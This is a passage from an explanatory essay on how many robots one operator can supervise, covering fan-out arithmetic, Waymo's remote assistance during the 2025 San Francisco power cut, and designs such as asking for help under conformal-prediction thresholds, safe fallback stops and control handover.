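A robot that runs for nine minutes alone and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 1 + 9/1, or 10. The operator spends a minute on each robot in turn and gets back to the first one just as it needs help. Doubling the neglect time would raise the fan-out to 19, and so would a better display that halved the interaction time.

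This works only if the operator keeps perfect time. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo) calls that a severe limitation, because real operators get distracted or spend slightly longer on a robot than necessary. Goodrich and others extended the formula to include the time needed to switch between robots. If our operator needs 20 seconds to work out where each robot is and what it was doing, every visit takes 80 seconds instead of 60. The fan-out drops to 1 + 540/80, or 7.75, so the operator can handle seven robots.

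Cummings and colleagues also accounted for the time robots spend waiting for help. Robots rarely need help at exact one-minute intervals, so sometimes two need it at once and one has to wait. The table shows what happens if the nine minutes and the one minute are averages and the actual times vary at random. The figures come from a standard queueing model and ignore switching time.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Robots working at any moment |
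|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 |

With ten robots, the supposed limit, a robot waits two minutes on average for one minute of help, even though the operator is idle a sixth of the time. Adding five more robots raises the average number working by only 1.3. If all ten robots need help at once, the last one waits nine minutes.

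A robot that stops safely only loses time while it waits for the operator, but one that keeps moving while its performance declines could do damage before the operator gets to it.

The number of robots per operator varies enormously. Whetten and colleagues cite earlier work in which two or three operators shared one robot, and other work in which one operator controlled 12 to 16. *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, a Communications of the ACM article from about 2019, quotes the head of Cognicept Systems, a Singapore company whose operators remotely rescue other firms' delivery robots. He estimated that it takes 300 to 500 robots to keep one operator fully employed, which means each robot would need about 1 to 1.6 minutes of help per eight-hour shift. He had a commercial interest in the estimate, and if an operator is always busy, robots wait in a long queue for help. Another researcher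 warned in the same article that operators might burn out from constantly switching between different types of robot.

Brown and colleagues suggest another way for one person to supervise more robots, which is to treat a whole swarm as one unit, because attention and working memory limit how many robots a person can follow individually. The robots hold a formation, such as a flock or a ring, by reacting to their neighbours, and the operator influences the group through a few of its members. Fan-out is then the number of swarms a person can supervise, not the number of robots. The formula is still based on the assumption that performance declines without attention, which is wrong for swarms that show neglect benevolence.

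### Six robots, fourteen robots

*Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012), written for the Canadian military, covered 53 publications. Giving operators more uncrewed vehicles generally increased their workload and reduced their awareness of the situation, but the effect on performance was inconsistent. Automation and displays that used more than one sense relieved some of the strain. The review is old, and most uncrewed military vehicles then still needed several people each.

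The amount of work available for extra robots may help explain why their effect is inconsistent. Whetten and colleagues had 48 novices do a simulated bomb-disposal exercise, either alone or in pairs. In one version, each person or pair had six robots that searched five buildings for bombs. In a harder version, they also had eight robots that cleared mines outdoors. The researchers counted what each person or pair achieved in 20 minutes.

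| Measure | One operator | Two operators together |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in use, six-robot version | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Bombs found, six-robot version | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Mines found, 14-robot version | 28 | 30.5 |

People working alone with six robots kept only three or four in use. With a second operator, teams used one more robot and found some more bombs, but hardly any more mines. Whetten and colleagues think the gains were small partly because extra robots could do little to speed up a search of five buildings, and because the mines near the doors, which people found first, were easier to find than the scattered ones that remained.

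In both versions, each member of a pair controlled over 35% fewer robots than someone working alone. In the 14-robot version, they also had attention to spare, answering 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reporting 27% less time pressure. Whetten and colleagues conclude that a lower fan-out does not always mean worse performance. That is true of the team's total, but each person in a pair found only about half as many mines as someone working alone, and an employer would be paying two people.

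Whether the second wage is worth paying depends on how the spare attention is used. In the experiment, participants used it to answer questions that did not count towards the score. In a separate computer simulation, Whetten and colleagues found that teams with spare capacity could outperform teams working at or near their maximum. They therefore argue against maximising fan-out for its own sake, since an employer wants the whole team to perform well. A manager can always raise fan-out by letting robots wait longer. The experts in Brisbane, who directed only three or four robots each, already left detections waiting for more than a minute and a half on average.

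The harder version of the experiment added a different task as well as more robots, so it does not isolate the effect of adding robots. Participants had less than half an hour of training. The experiment provides better evidence that a second person makes the work easier than it does about how many robots a trained operator can manage.

### Seventy operators and 3,000 cars

Driverless-car companies operate at much higher ratios of cars to operators. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote operators were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per operator. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the operators as "overseeing" the cars, but Waymo says they only answer requests, so the ratio measures how many cars rely on each operator for answers.

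The true ratio could be higher or lower than 43. The fleet presumably includes cars that are parked or charging, which need no advice. But the 70 operators include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 may be free to answer ordinary questions.

Nobody outside Waymo can say whether 70 operators are enough, because the company does not disclose how often its cars ask for help. If each request took 30 seconds, for example, 70 operators could clear 140 a minute. With 3,000 cars on the road, the operators would fall behind if each car asked for help more than about once every 21 minutes. The queue would then grow until so many cars were waiting that the rest sent requests no faster than the operators could answer them.

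Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 400 miles a minute. If 70 operators could clear 140 requests a minute, they could answer one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drove. A car that sent a request that often would hardly count as driverless, so the operators may well have plenty of time on an average day.

Sharing operators across the whole fleet also helps. Suppose the cars send 100 requests a minute, one per car every half hour, and each car's requests are independent of the others'. Under the same queueing model, fewer than one request in 200 has to wait. When one car needs help with roadworks in Phoenix, most of the others are driving normally, so the total number of requests hardly changes from minute to minute.

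The ratio of 43 to one may be out of date, because Waymo has grown since February. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that by September 2026 the company ran a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas, and that it keeps exact fleet sizes secret.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. Waymo (2026) gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service.

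Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car asks a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The company detected the first dark signals at about noon and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal, and operators took longer to reply. Some cars stayed at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

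City officials remember the day differently. The head of San Francisco's emergency management department said problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Waymo admits that waiting for a person's confirmation helped cause the blockages, but it is hard to say how much. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says that these include stops for congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and routine traffic, and does not say how many were at dark signals. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one such stop for every four crossings.

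After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. Even a small share of stops can do serious harm. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

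Some of the stops could have had other causes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. The outage could have both triggered the cars' requests for help and weakened the connection they needed to receive it. Waymo's account mentions a backlog but no lost connections. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

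The confirmation step was a precaution that Waymo says it introduced in its early deployment and had found effective in smaller power cuts. With a small fleet, asking a person took a few seconds and might have prevented a crash. By December 2025 it had become a bottleneck, although the company says its cars could confidently recognise dark signals in most situations. Waymo has not published how often an operator's answer changed what a car was about to do, and without that figure one cannot judge whether the step was still worth having.

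Waymo made two main changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can react sooner. The company can also mark a whole region as being without power, so that its cars cross dark junctions more decisively. A Waymo director told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo therefore largely removed the human check that had been overloaded. This makes sense if the cars judge dark junctions well, but a wrong instruction to a whole region could mislead every car in it at once.

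### Many robots with the same problem

A shared pool of operators is efficient because cars usually ask for help at different times, but during the power cut hundreds of cars had the same reason to ask at once. Suppose, again for illustration, that 70 operators can clear 140 requests a minute and that ordinary requests from the whole fleet take up 100 of those. If 500 cars in a blacked-out district each reach a dark signal every two minutes and ask for confirmation, they add 250 requests a minute, for a total of 350. In the first minute, 210 requests go unanswered. A few such hours would barely change the yearly average of requests per operator.

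Answering all 350 requests promptly would take at least 175 operators, two and a half times as many as were on duty, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Bilal Mahmood, the San Francisco supervisor who led the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to bring in many more staff in an emergency. Waymo would not say when it would increase its capacity. Extra operators would have to be trained, available immediately and connected to the cars.

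Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of operators alone, though he labels this as speculation about Waymo. He also noticed in pictures of the power cut that some Waymo cars were blocking others. If operators answer requests in the order they arrive, they may tell a car at the back of a jam to proceed while the car at the front is still waiting. Clearing the jam requires someone to see the cars as a group and free them in the right order. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since introduced a system for prioritizing problems.

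The city's emergency staff, who could have told Waymo which car was blocking a fire engine, also had to wait because so many cars were in trouble. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mary Cummings, the engineering professor who argued that people must be in the loop where uncertainty is likely, said the event showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

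Some problems that affect many robots at once cannot be solved remotely, even if operators can respond quickly. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. Advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, so the limit is then the number of people available to collect the cars.

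A company can also put fewer robots at risk. Waymo said it had tracked the weather and reduced its fleet before a storm flooded streets in the San Francisco area on 18 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still could not get through the water and caused traffic jams. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m.

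## What designs depend less on constant supervision?

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars waited at dark junctions for operators who could not answer fast enough. Employing enough operators for the worst hour of the year is expensive. Designers can instead build robots that need a person's help less often, or only when the person doesn't have to hurry. The table compares five ways to do this, and a single robot can combine them.

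| Design | What the person does | When | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for help when unsure | Chooses an option or corrects a movement | When the robot asks | The robot is confident and wrong, or the person answers wrongly |
| Fallback states and built-in limits | Sets the limits, and collects a robot that cannot restart | Before use, and after a stop | Stopping is dangerous in that place, or the sensors miss the hazard |
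| Automatic checks on robot and operator | Recovers a robot that has frozen | After the check stops the robot | An error that no check covers |
| Switching control | Drives the parts that the robot does badly | When a rule or the operator's judgement calls for it | Nobody notices that control should change hands |
| Testing and review | Tests the robot, sets its limits and studies its records | Before and after operation | A new kind of failure during operation |

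### Asking when unsure

A robot that asks for help when it is unsure needs an operator on call, but nobody has to watch it between requests. It is hard to decide how unsure the robot must be before it asks. Many robots now plan their tasks with a language model, which can assign a confidence to each possible action but often assigns high confidence to wrong ones. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to set the threshold for asking, by checking the model's confidence against cases where people know the right answer.

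Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.

Before the robot starts work, people collect example cases and mark the right answer in each. For every example, the software calculates a score:

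score = 1 − the model's confidence in the right answer

A high score means that the model assigned low confidence to the right answer. The designers choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. With N examples, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the score q in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. The robot then keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. It acts if it keeps only one option and asks a person to choose if it keeps several.

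Nine examples might have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. If the designers accept a 20% failure rate, q is the eighth score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.70, and the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.30. If they accept only 10%, q is the ninth score, 0.90, and the threshold falls to 0.10.

| Confidence in the plastic bowl | Confidence in the metal bowl | With 20% failures accepted | With 10% failures accepted |
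|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | Asks | Asks |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | Uses the plastic bowl | Asks |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | Uses the metal bowl | Uses the metal bowl |

The method works because a new case from the same source as the nine examples is equally likely to take any place when all ten are ranked by score. Its score therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest example score, in which case the robot keeps the right option. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by the step at which the model was least confident in the right answer, so that the guarantee applies to the whole task.

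The last row of the table shows a robot that is confidently wrong. The guarantee allows such errors up to the accepted rate, and it applies only on average. If one task in ten involves a metal bowl, a robot could meet an 85% target by getting 90% of the other tasks right and only 40% of the metal-bowl tasks. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the examples, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) considers less plausible when a task takes many steps.

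Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot can carry out whatever it plans, and that the operator always answers correctly. Suppose the right option is among those the robot keeps in 85% of tasks, and the robot asks for help in two-thirds of them. If the operator chooses wrongly 5% of the time, the success rate falls by about three percentage points, to 82%. Even when wrong answers barely change the average, one can be serious, as when a Waymo car in Austin passed a loading school bus after an operator answered wrongly.

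In tests on real robots, KnowNo came close to its targets but needed a lot of help. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. With a target of 75%, it completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85% made a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. It asked for help in 67% of trials. Ren and colleagues made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions might ask less. Still, an operator responsible for several robots like these would rarely be free.

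### Fewer and better questions

Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions without weakening the guarantee. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to keep fewer possible actions by penalising it for keeping a wrong action alongside the right one. Before training, the model was so often confident in the wrong action that it had to keep all six possible actions and ask the operator at every step. Conformal prediction can therefore meet its guarantee with a very bad model, but only by leaving every decision to the operator.

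In a simulated grid of rooms and objects, with a 95% reliability target, ordinary training reduced requests for help to 12.7% of steps, and the new training reduced them to 9.7%. The share of missions completed without any questions rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. Changing the target made a larger difference. The same model asked for help at 1.0% of steps with an 85% target and 13.3% with a 96% target, so an employer who wants a more reliable robot must pay for more operator time.

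Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A model that handles images and text then compares these descriptions with the instruction, and can also choose "none of the above". If only one movement remains after calibration, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to take over and correct the movement, and later learns from the correction.

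With this method, people had to intervene for 6% of the time it took to put a cup in a bin and 5% of the time it took to insert a block. With HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and steps in when they see fit, the figures were 10% and 6%. The comparison counts an answer to a question as a single time step, which makes the new method look slightly better than it is. But it also leaves out the time people spent watching under HG-DAgger, and removing that task may save more time than reducing interventions. The new method's main weakness is its reliance on the predicted result. If the software describes a block as in the hole when it would land beside it, the robot's confidence will be based on that error.

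A separate monitor could catch some of the errors a robot makes with high confidence. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes one that reads the internal activity of the model controlling a robot, estimates how far the task has progressed, and raises an alarm if progress departs from the expected course. It detected failures about as well as, or better than, monitors that rely on a second large model. Such monitors need calibrating too, and *SAFECAST* (2026) describes a method meant to keep them reliable when the robot's working conditions differ from those in the calibration data.

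The robot also has to consider who is answering. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) notes that a person's guidance may be late, inconsistent or poor, and trains a robot to consider how useful help would be in its current situation. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) examines how people with different knowledge of the scene or the robot's interface respond to the same request. Someone who cannot tell which bowl is metal may choose badly even if the robot words its question well.

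People may also refuse to help, so the robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) estimates how likely its partner is to agree and divides the work accordingly. In one run, the partner refused twice and the estimate fell to 5%. After the robot explained that it could not use scissors, the partner accepted the next two requests and the estimate rose to 80%. The robot asks for help too often when the estimate is too high, and attempts steps it usually fails when the estimate is too low.

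### Stopping without an operator

A robot needs a safe fallback state while it waits for an answer. Limits on its speed, force and working area make that state easier to reach, and neither the limits nor the fallback depends on anyone's attention.

The effect of a speed limit follows from the distance a robot needs to stop:

distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the time before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which they slow the robot. A warehouse robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops within 1.4 metres if its own sensors trigger the brakes in 0.2 seconds. If a remote operator has to see the hazard and press a button, which might take 1.5 seconds, it travels 4 metres. At half a metre per second, the automatic brakes stop it in about 16 centimetres. Slowing to a quarter of the speed also cuts the energy of a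 collision to a sixteenth, because that energy depends on the square of the speed.

A limit on force protects someone the sensors have missed, since the arm stops pushing before it injures them. A limit on area, whether a fence or a boundary in the robot's map, keeps the robot away from places where its designers don't trust it. The engineers who set these limits make the same judgement as an operator with a stop button, but they make it in advance and have time to take measurements.

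Stopping works as a fallback only where it is safe to stay put. A drone whose motors stop will fall, and the Waymo cars that halted in San Francisco blocked emergency vehicles. Designers may have to change how a robot moves so that it can stop safely. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS* how their team, WPI-CMU, did this for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge. Their two-legged robot could walk reliably at 0.4 metres per second. In the contest, the team had it take one 40-centimetre step every four seconds, a quarter of that speed, so that it could pause at any point in its walk.

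A fallback also leaves the robot's task unfinished. A robot that stops whenever its sensor readings are unclear may be safe but almost useless, and someone has to deal with each stop that it can't end by itself. The fallback can't help with a hazard that the robot fails to detect, unless the robot's speed or force is already low enough to be harmless.

### Freezing the robot and guarding the operator

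The WPI-CMU robot also had software that stopped it when it was about to push itself over, a common problem in the contest. When a robot leans on a stuck door or a jammed tool, the object pushes back and can topple the robot even though it is hardly moving.

The software's warning sign builds on the capture point, roughly the spot where a moving robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. WPI-CMU added a correction for outside forces. In simplified form, the corrected capture point is

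x + v × √(z/g) + F × z / (m × g)

where x is the position of the robot's centre of mass, v its speed, z its height above the ground and m the robot's mass. F is the force pushing on the robot, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the result leaves a safe region inside the outline of the feet, the robot freezes.

An invented example shows why the correction matters. A 150-kilogram robot is drifting backwards at 0.1 metres per second, with its centre of mass one metre up and directly over the middle of its feet. Its ordinary capture point is 3.2 centimetres behind the middle, within a safe region that extends 8 centimetres back. But a jammed drill is also pushing the robot backwards with a force of 80 newtons, about the weight of an 8-kilogram load. Correcting for this force moves the capture point back another 5.4 centimetres to 8.6, outside the safe region, so the robot freezes.

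In the team's second run, the robot's forearm broke as the robot began to cut a wall, wedging the drill and pushing the robot backwards. The software cancelled the arm's movements but kept the balance control running, and the operator then worked the robot free. In an earlier rehearsal, the robot was stepping sideways when its head guard caught on a door frame. The software detected the sideways force and kept both feet on the ground until the operator could help.

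The software detects the danger and freezes the robot, which gives the operator minutes instead of about a second to diagnose the problem and decide what to do. Freezing works because the robot itself is causing the force, as the software's designers assumed. It would be less useful against a gust of wind or someone shoving the robot.

WPI-CMU was the only team to attempt every task on both days without a fall or physical help from people, and it scored 14 of 16 points. An automatic freeze saved the robot from two falls in the finals, but slow walking and careful operators also helped. The automatic check covered only one kind of failure, so operators still had to watch for others. On the first day, they spotted a bad step that left one foot straddling two concrete blocks, stopped the robot and worked out how to recover it.

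Because operators also make mistakes, Atkeson and colleagues proposed interfaces that prevent errors, limit their effects or let the operator undo them. They wanted no typing, no check boxes and as few options as possible, and suggested that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

They did not test this proposal, and it conflicts with their finding that operators across the teams wanted to control their robots at many levels, from a single joint to a whole task, and to switch quickly between them. The operator who freed the jammed drill, for example, needed more than two buttons. A designer might resolve the conflict by showing the simple controls by default and the detailed ones only once the robot has frozen, when a hurried mistake is less likely.

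### Switching control

Another way to reduce supervision is to divide the work so that the operator attends only to what the robot does badly. The simplest division is fixed. WPI-CMU's operators could steer a vehicle through the robot despite a considerable delay, but struggled to control its speed by telling the robot how to press the accelerator. The team let the robot hold a slow, steady speed that the operator had chosen, while the operator steered. The team believed that this and a better display made the driving reliable.

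*The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Krishnan and Li, 2023) compared two such divisions with manual control. Thirteen people used a remote arm to sort three objects into boxes. Under shared control, the person moved the arm near an object and the robot did the precise grasping and placing. Under supervisory control, the robot did everything and the person confirmed or corrected its actions. When the robot made no errors, the task took 116 seconds by hand, 83 seconds with shared control and 44 seconds with supervisory control. People looked at the relevant parts of the screen for 48% of the task under supervisory control, compared with 71% by hand.

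The researchers then made the robot fail at one to three of its six actions, for instance by reaching for the wrong object. Five of 78 trials failed under shared control and seven of 78 under supervisory control, too small a difference to favour either. Every trial contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. An operator whose robot fails once a week would probably catch a smaller share of errors. One participant preferred more automation so they could "focus on other duties even if the robot is unreliable", an attitude that can lead to complacency.

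A designer can let the operator change how work is divided with the robot during a task. In Chiou and colleagues' maze experiment, people who could switch between steering the robot and choosing its destinations did best overall.

| Control method | Average time (seconds) | Average collisions | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 430 | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Choosing destinations only | 484 | 0.61 | 35.2 |
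| Switching between them | 414 | 0.57 | 41.4 |

Everyone had trained until they could finish a practice course without a collision. Most of the joystick collisions happened while people were solving puzzles meant to distract them. People who could switch methods were able to let the robot drive during the puzzles. They took only about 4% less time than with the joystick alone, but had about a quarter as many collisions. They had to keep judging which method to use, and some said this was more stressful than choosing destinations, but also more fun. Chiou and colleagues point out that an operator who is too busy to drive well may also be too busy to hand over control, and that there is no obvious way for software to detect this.

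The robot can also decide when to hand over control. In *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues had seven people play a memory game on one screen while supervising a simulated robot dog that fetched tennis balls on another. In one round, people took over when they thought the dog needed help. In the other, the dog beeped when its confidence was low. The dog found an average of 24.0 balls with the beeps and 19.3 without them. People also did slightly better at the memory game with the beeps, but that difference could be due to chance.

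Before this test, the researchers had compared four measures of confidence in 200 simulated mazes. The best one flagged 82.7% of the situations in which the dog would choose badly and 9.1% of those in which it would choose well. The dog chose well in about 92% of situations, so out of 1,000 it would call for help correctly in 68 and unnecessarily in 84, which means more than half of its calls would be false alarms. In another 14 it would choose badly without calling, and nobody would be watching. The dog visited some situations more often than others, and in practice it handed over control for only about 3% of its actions.

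### What each side must see, predict and direct

All these rules start by asking how much the robot should do by itself. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues, who criticised the ten-level scale of automation, think this is the wrong starting point. In their 2012 paper, *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, they tested what happens when a machine becomes more independent but no better at working with its human partner. Each of 24 students worked with a software character, not a physical robot, to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order.

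The character worked at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the student ordered every action. At the third, the student told it to find or deliver a colour, and it chose where to search. At the highest, it did the whole task by itself. It never made a mistake, but it reported only that it had finished an assignment. Neither player could see where the other was.

Students gave the character fewer orders as its autonomy increased, but found it harder to tell what it was doing or would do next. At the highest level, the two players often carried the same colour at once and got in each other's way at doors. Players lost or misplaced ten blocks, five of them at this level. Asked which team had performed best, 63% of students chose the third level and 17% the highest.

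The evidence on speed is weaker. The differences in average time could easily be due to chance. Johnson and colleagues report that 83% of students were not fastest at the highest level, but we would expect 75% even if all four levels were equally good. The experiment shows a problem with silent autonomy, but it didn't test whether sharing information would solve it, because no version had the independent character share what it knew.

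*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for designing systems that depend less on constant supervision. Slides from IHMC (2017), the Florida institute where the method originated, list three requirements that follow from this method. Each party must be able to see what matters about the other (observability), anticipate what it will do (predictability) and influence it (directability).

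When a hospital robot delivers medicine, a nurse on the ward needs to see whether it has the right drawer, predict when it will arrive, and be able to redirect it if a patient moves. The robot needs to detect whether someone is there to unlock the drawer. No one needs anything from the robot while it waits for a lift, so it doesn't have to be watched then. The method still relies on designers to foresee the dependencies, and an unusual failure can create one they did not list.

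### Judgement before and after a run

People can also supervise a robot without being there while it works, through what Baum and Laux call anticipatory and asynchronous correction. KnowNo already relies on judgements made in advance. Its users choose the acceptable failure rate, and people label examples beforehand, without having to hurry. Labelling 400 examples of a multi-step task took about four hours, and those labels affect every later decision the robot makes.

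Testing can reveal failures before they cause harm, but finding rare failures takes many tests. If a robot completes n independent missions without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 missions, testers need about 30,000 missions in a row without a failure. Each software update that changes the robot's behaviour weakens the earlier evidence.

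The tests must also resemble the real work. At the Robotics Challenge, three teams had software bugs that they had not found when practising on copies of the course. KAIST, the winning team, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. WPI-CMU had to change settings that had been stable in its own laboratory, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. Atkeson and colleagues doubted that more simulation, or mathematical proofs about the software, would have helped much. They objected that a proof rests on assumptions about the physical world. That objection still applies, although proof tools have improved since 2015, because a longer drill bit can make those assumptions false even when the proof is sound.

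Reviewing records afterwards catches some of what testing misses. Atkeson and colleagues learned how common operator errors were only after the contest, when they collected the teams' own reports. A reviewer can pause a recording, compare it with others and spend hours on a decision that was made in two seconds. But a review cannot prevent the first accident, and the resulting fix may not work. Waymo changed its software after its cars illegally passed school buses, but more such incidents followed. Reviewers also need the authority to change or withdraw the robot, or their findings will have no effect.

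A company could also use records to check whether supervision is worthwhile. It could log what the robot was about to do each time an operator stepped in, then work out what would have happened without the intervention, as Jiang and colleagues did in simulated tunnels. *RESCUE* (2026) applies this idea to failure alarms, which can predict failure accurately but still be useless if they sound too late for the operator to help. It restores a robot's control model to a saved moment, tries the interventions that an alarm could trigger, and compares how much effort it then takes to finish the task.
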